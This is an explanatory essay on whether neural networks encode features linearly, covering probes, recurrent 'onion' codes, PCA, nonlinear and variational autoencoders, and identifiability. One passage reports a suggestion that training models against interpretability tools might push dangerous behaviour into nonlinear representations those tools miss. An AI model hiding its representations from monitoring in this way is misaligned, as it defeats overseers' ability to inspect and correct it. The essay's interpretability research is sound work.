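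The time of day shifted activations around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted them by similar amounts. Moving an activation along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for an event, but moving it in a direction outside the plane shifted the prediction by an hour or two. The activations also fell into seven clusters in ordinary web text, with little between them.

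These results mean that the days of the week are easier for a linear probe to decode, because it only has to separate seven clusters. A linear classifier with one score per day can do this. A researcher who fitted a smooth curve through the clusters and interpreted the points in between would be attributing information to the activations that the model does not encode.

Other work has found more complicated curves. Lee and colleagues list a 2025 study by Kantamneni and Tegmark in which three language models represented the numbers in addition problems on a helix. One coordinate of a helix grows with the number while the other two trace a circle, so a linear probe can read the number's size from the growing coordinate. Parity is harder for a linear probe to read. If the helix makes one turn every ten numbers, even and odd numbers alternate along it, and no flat boundary in those three dimensions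 separates them.

Finding a curve in a model's activations does not show that the model computes with it. Gupta and colleagues cite studies in which similar shapes arose from statistical regularities in the data. They also cite a study in which a model represented cyclic concepts on a circle but did not use the circle for the computation.

### Magnitude codes in recurrent networks

The clearest violation of linear encoding in Lee and colleagues' survey comes from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a running summary in a single vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained networks of gated recurrent units (GRUs) to memorise a sequence of tokens and then repeat it. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, distinguished the positions in the sequence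 by magnitude. The researchers had expected the networks to store the token at each position in its own set of directions.

A sequence of two tokens, each either A or B, illustrates the principle. Suppose the network adds 1 to a unit if the first token is A and 0.1 if the second is A. The unit's value is then:

| Sequence | Value | Is the second token A? |
|---|---|---|
| BB | 0 | No |
| BA | 0.1 | Yes |
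| AB | 1 | No |
| AA | 1.1 | Yes |

A threshold of 0.5 perfectly separates the sequences by their first token, but no threshold does this for the second token, which alternates as the value rises. If the four sequences are equally common, the correlation between the value and the second token is only 0.10, and the best threshold gives the correct second token 75% of the time. Adding another unit that counts B in the same way would not help, because its value is always 1.1 minus the first unit's.

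A nonlinear decoder can read both tokens in sequence. It first checks whether the value is above 0.5. If so, the first token is A, and the decoder subtracts 1. The remainder, 0 or 0.1, gives the second token. Longer sequences need further layers at smaller scales, each readable only after the decoder has removed the larger ones. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion representations" and explain that any single direction cuts across several layers.

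Relabelling made a linear probe work in Othello, but it does not help here, because the label "which token came second" is already the information the network needs for its task. However, the larger networks, with 128 units or more, did learn a separate linear subspace for each position. This suggests that magnitude codes arise when a network is short of dimensions, although Csordás and colleagues found that the larger networks' representations were also compatible with onion-based mechanisms. The task was artificial, so the results are weak evidence about large language models.

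### Answers that only an MLP probe could read

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, gives a rough count for language models. He tested six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on twelve simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter. For each of the 72 combinations of model and task, he tried three ways of reading the correct answer from the activations.

The *logit lens* applies the model's final output step to an earlier activation and lists the tokens the model would predict from it. The *tuned lens* first corrects the activation for differences between layers. Nadaf used a restricted version that only rescales each unit and adds a constant. The third method was an MLP probe with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, which he trained on the correct answers.

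A lens counted as successful if the correct token was among its ten highest-scoring tokens for more than 10% of examples at some layer. The MLP probe also had to beat an identical probe trained on shuffled answers, a control task, by at least 5 percentage points. The results were:

| Method that could read the answer | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61 |
| Tuned lens but not logit lens | 1 |
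| MLP probe only | 5 |
| None of these | 5 |

Nadaf describes the five combinations in the third row as nonlinearly encoded. The largest gap was for first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, where the logit lens found the answer 8% of the time and the MLP probe found it 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control.

His comparison, however, did not include a linear probe trained on the answers, and such a probe could use any direction. The logit lens has no trained parameters of its own and reads each token along a direction fixed by the model's output step. The tuned lens is trained to match the final layer's activation, without using the correct answers. The five answers may therefore be linearly encoded along directions that neither lens reads, so the study does not establish that any of them is encoded nonlinearly.

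Two of the five cases involve capital cities. Merullo and colleagues found that a linear map works for this kind of relation, though in other models. In one of the two cases, which uses the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, there is also a simpler reason for the logit lens to fail. Nadaf took the activations from prompts without worked examples, on which the model named the correct capital only 8% of the time, compared with 84% when given five examples. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction, so it could hardly have done well.

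The last row also does not show that the answers were absent. Three of its five combinations use a task whose answer is an object's colour. The task has only about eight possible answers, so a probe allowed ten guesses can score highly without using the activation, and the test could not have detected colour information even if it was there. The MLP probe scored over 80% on these three combinations, but the control scored higher.

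The MLP probe also did poorly on some tasks where the logit lens did well. For capital cities in the base version of Gemma 2 9B, the logit lens scored 93% and the MLP probe scored 0%. Nadaf tested the probe on countries that were not in its training data. Few countries share a capital, so the probe had probably never learned to output most of the correct answers.

Steering succeeded in ten of the eleven combinations that the logit lens could not read, failing only for capitalising words in the base version of Mistral 7B. Nadaf calculated a *function vector*, the difference between average activations with and without worked examples in the prompt, and added it to the activations for new prompts. In the ten successful combinations, the models then answered correctly in 40% to 100% of cases. This shows that the models could do the tasks, but not that the answer was in the activations before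 steering, because the vector may have caused later layers to compute it.

Evidence from failed steering is even less direct. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that adding a single direction to the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat controls a behaviour less reliably when examples with and without the behaviour overlap along that direction. Braun suggests that some behaviours are represented nonlinearly. Overlap could also mean that the direction is a poor estimate or that the examples are noisy.

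### Why networks may favour linear encodings

Most successful readings so far have been linear, and network architecture may be part of the reason. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) point out that transformers pass much of their information through linear steps. The output layer computes each token's score as a weighted sum of the final activation, and attention copies information between positions with a linear map. They argue that any feature the network reads through these linear steps must lie in a subspace that does not depend on the context.

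The proof assumes that a linear step reads a feature $f$ from the activation $h$ as $w \cdot h$. If two contexts give the same reading, their activations can differ only in directions orthogonal to $w$, which do not affect the reading. In every context, therefore, all the information this step can get about $f$ comes from the component of $h$ along $w$.

The theorem assumes that a linear step can decode the feature, so it covers only features that a linear probe could read. It does not rule out nonlinearly encoded features. A transformer's MLP layers also read from the residual stream, and a few hidden units are enough to compute XOR.

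In the same paper, Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. In some runs the network reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In other runs the network arranged the numbers on a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. So a nonlinear output step allows nonlinear encodings but doesn't require them. BlueDot's classifier fits this pattern, since the layer that stores "country" feeds into further MLP layers.

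The paper offers evidence that many features in ordinary language models do have consistent directions. If they do, the activation for the word "France", for example, should point in a similar direction to the activation for a phrase that only implies France. Saurez and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 8B on four sets of concepts. In 86% to 98% of attention heads, depending on the set, the activation for a concept's name matched examples of that concept better than examples of others.

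Lee and colleagues note that the main mathematical arguments for linear encoding apply to the last layer, just before the output step. Yet linear probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers, and several of the reported nonlinear encodings were in the last layer. Their survey treats the reason for this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

Interference between features offers an explanation that applies to every layer. A commenter on *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, an informal essay by a researcher who writes as beren, argues that nonlinear codes are fragile when many features share a layer. Suppose a feature has strength $z$ along some direction and the other features add a small error $\delta$. A linear reading is off by $\delta$. A reading that depends on the square is off by

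$$(z + \delta)^2 - z^2 = 2z\delta + \delta^2,$$

so the error grows with the strength of the feature. With $z = 3$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the linear reading is off by 0.2 and the squared one by 1.24. A network that stores thousands of overlapping features would have reason to avoid such codes. BlueDot's classifier had only eight features to store in 64 units, so it could use one with little interference.

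The essay gives circumstantial evidence for linearity, such as the success of adding and erasing directions. Its author guesses that networks are "90% linear" in their features, but calls this figure uncalibrated. He acknowledges that linear features may seem common only because researchers' tools detect them. He adds that training a model to satisfy interpretability tools might push dangerous behaviour into nonlinear representations that those tools miss. Another commenter cites work on erasing concepts with nonlinear methods, in which a different nonlinear classifier could still recover the erased concept.

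## How an autoencoder compresses activations

An autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct activations. Whether its code includes a given property therefore depends on how much the property changes the activations and whether the encoder and decoder can represent curved patterns.

### The training procedure

The researcher collects activations as for a probe, but needs no labels and can use every token of each text, so the datasets can be very large. For example, in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) used one billion residual-stream activations to train a diffusion model, a generative model that learns the distribution of its training data.

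The next step is normalisation. Subtracting the mean activation centres the data at zero. Dividing every unit by the same constant brings the values to a convenient size without changing the FVE of any reconstruction. Dividing each unit by its own standard deviation has a larger effect, because it makes a unit that barely varies count as much in the error as one that varies a lot.

The researcher then chooses an encoder, a code size and a decoder. Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, describes the simplest design, with one layer on each side:

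$$z = a(W_1 h + b_1), \qquad \hat h = a(W_2 z + b_2),$$

where $a$ is a function such as ReLU that acts on each entry separately. A ReLU at the output would rule out negative values, so an autoencoder for activations usually omits the second $a$. Its decoder is then linear. Batson, Haaf and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding*, who tested autoencoders on simple geometric shapes, put an extra layer of 64 units on each side of the code so that both the encoder and the decoder could be nonlinear.

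The code size $k$ is normally smaller than the number of units $d$, because otherwise the autoencoder could simply copy its input.

Training goes through the activations in batches. For each batch, the program computes the codes, the reconstructions and the squared error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the error. The loss of a nonlinear autoencoder, unlike that of a linear probe, is not convex, and training generally finds only a local minimum, as the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains. A property may therefore be missing from the code because training reached a poor minimum, so a careful researcher trains several autoencoders from different random starting weights.

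Finally, the researcher measures the FVE on activations not used in training. Tokens from the same document resemble one another, so holding out whole documents is safer than holding out random tokens.

### Linear autoencoders and PCA

If the encoder and decoder are both linear, the autoencoder finds the same subspace as *principal component analysis* (PCA), a standard method for reducing the number of dimensions in a dataset. PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on.

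For centred activations, the linear autoencoder computes $\hat h = W_2 W_1 h$. Whatever the encoder does, the reconstruction lies in the $k$-dimensional subspace spanned by the columns of $W_2$. The best encoder for a given decoder picks the point of that subspace nearest to $h$, which is the orthogonal projection $Ph$. By Pythagoras' theorem, the error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - Ph\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|h\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\|Ph\|^2.$$

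The first term on the right depends only on the data, so the error is lowest for the subspace that contains the most variance, which is the span of the first $k$ principal components. If $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_d$ are the variances along the principal components, the FVE is $(s_1 + \dots + s_k)/(s_1 + \dots + s_d)$.

A linear autoencoder finds the same subspace as principal component analysis, but its individual code units are not the principal components. Plaut notes that the units are generally correlated and in no particular order, whereas principal components are uncorrelated and sorted by variance. When he compressed images of handwritten digits from 784 pixels to 16 numbers, the decoder's columns looked entirely different from the first 16 principal directions.

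A linear autoencoder cannot help with nonlinearly encoded properties, because a linear probe can read nothing from the code that it could not already read from the activation. Each code unit is a weighted sum of activation values, so a weighted sum of code units is also a weighted sum of activation values: $w \cdot (W_1 h) = (W_1^\top w) \cdot h$.

### A circle described by one angle

To see what nonlinearity adds, suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 in a plane. The two coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of ½, so every direction contains half the total variance. PCA with one component therefore has an FVE of 0.5.

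A nonlinear autoencoder can use the angle $\varphi$ as its code. The encoder computes $\varphi$ from the two coordinates, and the decoder outputs $(\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi)$. The code is still a single number, but the reconstruction is almost perfect.

An autoencoder can achieve a lower reconstruction error than PCA with the same code size only if its decoder is nonlinear. With a linear decoder, all reconstructions from a one-number code lie on a straight line, and a linear encoder can already pick the nearest point on that line. The same argument holds for any code size $k$.

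The angle jumps from 360° back to 0° at some point on the circle, but neural networks normally compute continuous functions, so they cannot reproduce this jump. Let $E(\varphi)$ be any continuous code for the point at angle $\varphi$. The difference between the codes of opposite points, $E(\varphi) - E(\varphi + 180°)$, changes sign after half a turn, so it is zero somewhere in between, and two opposite points share a code. The decoder gives both the same reconstruction. The points are 2 apart, so the reconstruction is at least 1 away from one of them, which is no better than always predicting the centre of the circle.

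Kvalheim and Sontag (2025) generalize this to closed curves and surfaces in *Autoencoding Dynamics*. If the code has only as many numbers as the shape has dimensions, the worst error cannot fall below some fixed positive value, however large the networks are. But the average error can be arbitrarily small, because the region where the error is large can shrink almost to nothing.

Batson and colleagues saw this in practice. Their autoencoder for the circle reconstructed most points well but failed near one angle, where the error was about 1,000 times that of a typical point. The failure could appear anywhere when the training points were evenly spaced, but if part of the circle had few training points, it moved there. It disappeared when the autoencoder had two code units.

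For the days of the week, the break may do little harm to the reconstruction, because it can fall in one of the gaps that Gupta and colleagues found between the clusters. But it would still distort the code, because two neighbouring days, such as Saturday and Sunday, would be at opposite ends of the code's range.

### A factor that PCA misses

On the circle, PCA loses information because its code is too small. Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026), in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, constructed a dataset with a second kind of loss, in which nothing in the covariance points to the missing structure. Each data vector is

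$$h = \lambda u + S(\nu v + g).$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are two random directions of length about 1, and $g$ is Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 in every direction. The *latent factors* $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are two numbers, each with a mean of 0, that take new values for every example. The matrix $S$ divides the component along $v$ by $\sqrt{1 + \mathbb{E}[\nu^2]}$, which brings the variance in that direction back to 1, the same as for pure noise. The covariance of the data is

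$$\mathrm{Cov}(h) = I + \mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]\,uu^\top + c\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda\nu]\,(uv^\top + vu^\top),$$

where $c$ is a constant. If $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are uncorrelated, the last term is zero and $v$ drops out of the covariance. The direction $u$ stands out because it has extra variance, while $v$ looks like any other direction.

Uncorrelated factors can still depend on each other. In the paper's main example, $\lambda$ follows a standard normal distribution, and $\nu$ is $-\sqrt2$ when $|\lambda| < 0.674$ and $\sqrt2$ otherwise. So $\nu$ records whether $\lambda$ is in the middle half of its distribution, just as the property did in the interval example.

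The autoencoder has a single code unit and uses the same weights to encode and decode:

$$\hat h = w\,a(w \cdot h).$$

If $a$ is the identity function, this is PCA with one component. Training aligns $w$ with $u$, and $w$ overlaps with $v$ no more than it would by chance.

For a $w$ of length 1, the squared error of the linear autoencoder is $\|h\|^2 - (w \cdot h)^2$. The ReLU autoencoder has the same error when $w \cdot h$ is positive, but when $w \cdot h$ is negative, it outputs zero and its error is $\|h\|^2$. Training the ReLU autoencoder therefore favours a direction along which the data have a long positive tail.

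The data have no such tail along $u$, since $\lambda$ is symmetric, but tilting $w$ slightly from $u$ towards $v$ creates one. Examples with a large $|\lambda|$ have a positive $\nu$, so the tilt moves them up, and it moves the examples near the middle down. For a small tilt, the benefit of the longer tail outweighs the loss of variance along $u$.

The theorem describes this process when training starts from a random $w$ and minimises the exact expected loss, with the length of $w$ held fixed. Let $m_u$ and $m_v$ be the overlaps of $w$ with $u$ and $v$. Both start at around $1/\sqrt d$. Early in training they follow, approximately,

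$$\frac{dm_u}{dt} \approx -C_2\,m_u, \qquad \frac{dm_v}{dt} \approx -C_3\,m_u^2.$$

The constants depend on the activation function $a$ and on the distribution of the factors. $C_3$ is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2\nu]$, which is about 1.21 in the example. If $C_2$ is negative, $m_u$ grows exponentially. If $C_3$ is also nonzero, this growth drives $m_v$ away from zero. Both overlaps then reach a size that does not shrink as $d$ increases, in a time on the order of $\log d$. In the theorem, "recovering" a factor means only that the weights end up pointing partly along $v$, and the theorem does not specify how closely.

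If $\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2\nu]$ is zero but $\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3\nu]$ is not, a higher-order term can have the same effect. Which directions the autoencoder finds also depends on its activation function. In the main example, an autoencoder with tanh finds $u$ but not $v$, because tanh treats positive and negative values symmetrically, so a longer positive tail does not help. With squaring, the autoencoder finds neither direction in the time the theorem covers.

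Conde Mendes and colleagues also trained autoencoders on finite datasets with 2,000 dimensions. Autoencoders using ReLU or one of several similar functions recovered both directions, given enough examples, but they needed more examples than the linear autoencoder did to find $u$. The formulas for finite datasets come from a statistical physics method that is not fully rigorous here, but the simulations closely matched them.

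The linear autoencoder had consistently lower reconstruction error, in training and on new data. With one code unit, every reconstruction lies on the line through $w$, and the linear autoencoder outputs the point on that line nearest to the input, so no activation function can do better for the same direction. Yet the linear autoencoder's learned weights predicted the sign of $h \cdot v$ no better than chance, while the ReLU autoencoder's did substantially better. Selecting the autoencoder with the lowest reconstruction error would therefore have selected the worse one for predicting this sign.

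This theorem is about methods that work without labels, and it shows that a nonlinear autoencoder can respond to dependence that does not appear in the covariance. It does not show that an autoencoder can find what a linear probe misses, because $\nu$ is linearly encoded. The class means differ along $v$, so a linear probe given labels for $\nu$ could threshold $h \cdot v$ and be right about 92% of the time. The proof covers only one code unit and this particular kind of data.

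### How a high FVE can hide a lost property

PCA can also discard a property because the property accounts for little variance. In the earlier two-unit example, a code that lost "country" still had an FVE of 0.8, and the FVE can be much higher. Suppose one coordinate, $x_1$, has a variance of 100 and no relation to the property. A second, independent coordinate, $x_2$, is 1 when the text names a country and −1 when it does not. Both values are equally common, so the variance of $x_2$ is 1. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code keeps $x_1$ and loses the property, yet its FVE is $100/101$, or about 0.99.

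A nonlinear decoder could recover both $x_1$ and $x_2$. If $x_1$ always stays between −50 and 50, the encoder can output $x_1 + 100x_2$. This sum is positive exactly when the text names a country, so the decoder can read $x_2$ from the sign, then subtract $100x_2$ to get $x_1$. But this solution would raise the FVE by only one percentage point, so training may well produce the simpler code instead.

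Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would give the coordinates equal weight, but it would not necessarily increase a property's share of the variance, because a property in a real layer usually lies along a combination of units.

Trained networks give some properties far more variance than others. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained an MLP on 32 binary inputs to output two features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, an extension of XOR. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variance in the last hidden layer. When plotted on the first two principal components, the activations formed two clusters that corresponded to the easy feature, with almost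 no sign of the hard one.

Part of the gap arose because the network learned the easy feature first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained it on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The follow-up *Representation biases* (2025) adds that there are more ways to compute a nonlinear feature than a linear one, which tends to spread the nonlinear feature's variance over more dimensions.

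The hard feature was nonlinear in the inputs, but it had to be linearly readable in the last hidden layer because the output layer takes weighted sums of that layer's activations. A linear probe there would find the feature, but an autoencoder with a small code could easily lose it.

Similarly, *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) reports that image classifiers were more accurate when given only the low-variance components of the images than when given only the high-variance components, which matter most for reconstruction.

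### Different codes with the same reconstructions

Even when the code does contain the property, no single code unit need correspond to it. Take any invertible function $q$, apply it to the code, and undo it at the start of the decoder. The reconstructions do not change:

$$D\big(q^{-1}(q(E(h)))\big) = D(E(h)).$$

The FVE is also the same, so reconstruction error is no basis for preferring one code over the other. Statisticians call such a code *non-identifiable*.

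For example, let $c$ be 1 if a text names a country and 0 if not, and let $f$ be the same for food. An autoencoder might use the code $(c, f)$, with one unit for each property. It could equally well use $(c + f,\; c - f)$, in which neither unit alone always determines whether the text names a country. A linear probe could still recover $c$ by averaging the two units. The autoencoder could also use $(c \oplus f,\; f)$, where $\oplus$ means XOR. A nonlinear decoder can recover both properties from this code, but a linear probe cannot recover $c$. An autoencoder can therefore turn a linearly encoded property into a nonlinearly encoded one, or the reverse.

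Requiring the code units to be statistically independent narrows the choice enough when the data are a linear mixture of independent factors, at most one of them Gaussian, but not when the mixture is nonlinear. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) describes a 1952 construction by Georges Darmois that demonstrates the nonlinear case. For data with two coordinates, one code unit can be the first coordinate, and the other can be the rank of the second coordinate among examples with the same first coordinate, scaled from 0 to 1. This rank is spread evenly from 0 to 1 whatever the first coordinate is, so the two units are independent. Starting from the second coordinate gives another independent pair, and neither pair need match the factors that produced the data.

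Stronger assumptions can reduce the ambiguity. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) gives conditions under which an autoencoder recovers the original factors, except for their order and a separate transformation of each one. For linear autoencoders, *PCAE* (2026) notes that a penalty on the squared weights leaves only rotations and reflections of the code undetermined. Penalties that keep most code units inactive, as in sparse autoencoders, also favour some codes over others.

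### Variational autoencoders

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) limits how much information the code can carry instead of, or as well as, its number of dimensions. For each activation, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, $Q(z \mid h)$, rather than one code. The loss is

$$L(h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(z \mid h)\,\|\,P(z)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\big[\log P(h \mid z)\big].$$

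The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the *prior* $P(z)$. Because the prior does not depend on the activation, this term penalises storing information about the activation. The second term penalises poor reconstructions. If the decoder adds Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$, this term is the squared error divided by $2s^2$, plus a constant.

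The size of $s^2$ determines whether storing a property lowers the loss. Leaving the earlier coordinate, which is 1 or −1 depending on whether the text names a country, out of the code adds $1/(2s^2)$ to the loss. Storing it in a code unit with two equally likely values adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ instead. Storing it therefore gives a lower loss only if $s^2$ is below about 0.72, so a VAE with a noisier decoder may drop the property even when it has unused code units.

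An autoencoder trained in the ordinary way also learns little about situations that rarely or never occur in the sampled texts. In 2024 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, developed a way to train a VAE without running any texts through the network. In *Analytically Learning Variational Auto-Encoders*, Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson start from a formula for the distribution of the inputs, assuming that each input is a sum of independent features along fixed directions plus Gaussian noise. They then break the network into small steps, each applying a nonlinear function along only one direction.

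For such a step, they can calculate how the next layer's activations are distributed along any small set of directions, which is enough to compute the VAE's loss exactly, apart from rounding. Minimising that loss gives a VAE for the next layer, which serves as the input distribution for the following step.

The paper proves that the calculation is possible in a reasonable time, but lists several obstacles to using it. Features in real networks are often not independent. A layer with 1,000 units needs about 1,000 steps, and the errors accumulate. Even when a step leaves the activations unchanged, the new VAE may not reproduce the old distribution exactly. A VAE can also have a low loss while being badly wrong about the probability of rare events, which were the original reason for avoiding samples. The method also models every layer as a sum of features along fixed directions, so it assumes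 the linear representation hypothesis.

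## Reading a property from the autoencoder's code

After training an autoencoder, the researcher still needs labels to find out which part of the code, if any, tracks a given property.

This extra work is worthwhile because a failed linear probe does not show that the property is absent. As NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out in *Searching for Search*, a network may solve problems by proposing candidate solutions internally but store the candidates in a format that linear probes cannot find.

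*High-level interpretability*, a research agenda on detecting the goals of AI systems, describes probing a network that moves a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Linear probes on the later layers found the position of the cheese but did poorly on the position of a red gem, which the network did not need. The paper acknowledges that the gem's position might have been present but harder to detect. Probes on a randomly initialised network scored about the same for the gem, so training had not made its position easier to read linearly, but the trained network could still have encoded it nonlinearly.

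### An early proposal

Cunningham's *Distilled Representations Research Agenda* proposes compressing a network's state with an autoencoder while training the code to be close to values the researcher already knows. The proposal grew out of a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a powerful network to report what it represents about the world. If researchers train a reporter on questions with known answers, it may learn to translate what the network represents or to predict what a person would believe. Cunningham hoped that having to compress the network's state into the answers would favour translation.

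Cunningham tested the idea on random strings of bits, not on activations. The autoencoder compresses a string $s$ of $2N$ bits into $N$ numbers, with the loss

$$L = \mathrm{MSE}(s, \hat s) + \mathrm{MSE}(z, s_{1:N}),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and $s_{1:N}$ is the first half of the string. The second term pulls each code unit towards one of the first $N$ bits, but the loss does not specify where the other half should go. The encoder learned to hide it in small variations around the target values.

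For example, take two bits, $a$ and $b$. Suppose the only target is $z = a$ and the encoder outputs $z = a + 0.1(b - \tfrac12)$. The code is then −0.05, 0.05, 0.95 or 1.05. Its squared error from the target is only 0.0025, and a nonlinear decoder can recover both bits. If the encoder left $b$ out, the decoder's best guess for $b$ would be ½, with a squared error of 0.25.

The hidden bit alternates between 0 and 1 as $z$ rises, like the second token in the magnitude codes of recurrent networks. A linear probe on $z$ would therefore find $a$ but largely miss $b$, so the autoencoder has itself encoded $b$ nonlinearly.

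To remove the hidden information, Cunningham trained eight autoencoders separately, froze their decoders, and then trained a new encoder to work with all of them. In each batch, a randomly chosen decoder read the new encoder's output. The decoders used the same scheme for the first half of the string, but each had learned a different one for the second. The new encoder soon learned to communicate the first half, but the error on the second half was consistently higher than for a constant guess of ½, which Cunningham found strange. This may have happened because the decoders' outputs were close to 0 or 1. If half of the decoders output 1 for a bit and half output 0, the average squared error is 0.5, twice that of the constant guess.

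The method also worked when fewer than 1 in 50 strings came with target values, although it failed in some configurations, such as when the encoder was too weak. Cunningham warns that separate autoencoders might converge on the same scheme for information that people cannot interpret. Random bits are unlikely to cause this, but the structure in real activations might.

### Three ways to use the labels

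The simplest way to read a property from the code is to correlate each code unit with it. The researcher trains an autoencoder on unlabelled activations, freezes it, runs the labelled activations through the encoder and calculates one correlation coefficient per unit. The labels only affect which unit the researcher picks.

Choosing the code unit that correlates most strongly with the property can produce false findings when the code is large. For example, with 400 labelled texts and 10,000 roughly independent units, none related to the property, the largest correlation will typically be about 0.2 by chance. Choosing the unit using half of the texts and measuring its correlation on the other half removes this bias.

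Unit correlations also work best when a single unit encodes the property and nothing else. In the earlier code $(c + f,\; c - f)$ for country and food, each unit's correlation with "country" is only 0.71 if the two properties are independent and equally common, although the two units together determine country exactly.

A linear probe on the whole code can combine the units. It takes the frozen codes and the labels as input, and produces a prediction

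$$\hat y = \sigma(v \cdot E(h) + b).$$

This probe is a nonlinear function of the activation $h$, but only the weights $v$ and the constant $b$ are fitted to the labels. The encoder was fixed before any labels were used, so it cannot have learned the property from them.

The labels can also shape the code itself if the researcher trains the autoencoder and the probe together. For a labelled activation the loss is

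$$L = \|h - D(E(h))\|^2 + \beta\,\ell(\hat y, y),$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy and $\beta$ sets how much the labels count. Unlabelled activations contribute only the reconstruction error. The output is an encoder, a decoder and a probe, all fitted at once. Cunningham's loss is a variant in which the labels are target values for individual code units.

Joint training can preserve a property that reconstruction alone would discard, such as the coordinate for "country" that accounted for about 1% of the variance. But it also makes a high score harder to interpret. If $\beta$ is very large, reconstruction hardly matters, and the encoder and probe together are effectively an MLP probe trained on labels.

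### The interval example in one and two code units

The interval example shows when a linear probe on the code can succeed even though a linear probe on the activation fails. In this example, $x$ is uniform on $[-2, 2]$, the property holds when $|x| < 1$, and a linear probe on $x$ has an AUC of 0.5.

If an autoencoder compresses $x$ into one number, $z = E(x)$, and reconstructs $x$ exactly, no two values of $x$ can share a code, because the decoder would have to output both. A continuous encoder that never repeats a value on an interval must either always increase or always decrease. The examples with the property therefore still have codes in the middle, between $E(-1)$ and $E(1)$, with the others on both sides, and the AUC is still 0.5.

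The correlation can change, however, because the encoder may stretch the scale unevenly. With $z = e^x$, the correlation between the code and the property is −0.34. A researcher who looked only at unit correlations might conclude that the autoencoder had partly found the property, even though the code puts the examples in the same order as $x$ does.

A linear probe could read the one-number code $z = |x|$ perfectly, but this code loses the sign of $x$. Positive and negative values are equally common, so the decoder's best reconstruction is always 0, and the FVE is 0.

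With two code units, the autoencoder can reconstruct $x$ and make the property linearly readable:

$$z_1 = \max(x, 0), \qquad z_2 = \max(-x, 0).$$

The encoder needs only two ReLU units, and the decoder can be linear because $z_1 - z_2$ is $x$. The sum $z_1 + z_2$ is $|x|$, so a linear probe separates the classes perfectly by predicting the property when the sum is below 1.

Having two units does not guarantee this. The code $(x/2,\; x/2)$ also reconstructs $x$ exactly, since the decoder can add the two numbers, but a linear probe on it does no better than one on $x$. The codes compare as follows:

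| Code | FVE | Correlation of each unit with the property | AUC of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $e^x$ | 1 | −0.34 | 0.5 |
| $\lvert x \rvert$ | 0 | −0.87 | 1 |
| $\max(x, 0),\ \max(-x, 0)$ | 1 | −0.39 | 1 |
| $x/2,\ x/2$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Compression alone therefore does not make a property linear. The two-unit code that works is larger than its input, and it works because ReLU splits the axis. Four of the five codes reconstruct $x$ perfectly, so reconstruction loss does not favor the one that a linear probe can read.

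The choice between them has to depend on something else, such as the design of the encoder or a penalty on the code. *Projecting Assumptions* argues that each sparse autoencoder design rests on an assumption about how the network encodes concepts, and that this assumption affects which concepts the autoencoder can detect.

Whether a threshold on the code can read the property depends even more on chance when the activations form separate clusters than when they form a continuous range. In the XOR example, a one-number code can put the four different activations in any order without losing information. A threshold can read the property only if the two activations with the property have the two lowest or two highest code values, which is true of 8 of the 24 possible orders.

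NicholasKees and janus expect compression to make a network's own representations harder to find, because a compressed representation has fewer regularities to distinguish it from noise. The same could happen in an autoencoder's code.

A network may itself split an axis into two units. *Notes on internal objectives in toy models of agents* describes a hypothetical thermostat network with the hidden units $\max(T^* - T, 0)$ and $\max(T - T^*, 0)$, where $T$ is the room's temperature and $T^*$ the target. The network compares the two units to choose between heating and cooling. A linear probe on the hidden layer could add them to get the room's distance from the target, although the network never uses that distance. A property can therefore be linearly readable from a layer, or from an autoencoder's code, as a side effect of how the input is split.

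### Nonlinear probes without an autoencoder

A researcher with labels can skip the autoencoder and train a nonlinear probe directly on the activations. *Linear vs non-linear probes for interpretability* notes that linear and nonlinear probes usually take little effort to try but may not test what the researcher intends.

Nonlinear probes on the activations differ from reading the code mainly in how many parameters they have to fit to the labels. A quadratic probe has a constant term and a coefficient for every unit and every product of two units, including squares. That is 2,145 parameters for a layer of 64 units and about 8.4 million for a layer of 4,096. An MLP probe with 1,024 hidden units has about 4.2 million weights on the larger layer.

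A kernel probe instead compares a new activation with each labelled one:

$$\text{score}(h) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,K(h, h^{(i)}) + b, \qquad K(h, h') = e^{-\|h - h'\|^2 / 2\tau^2}.$$

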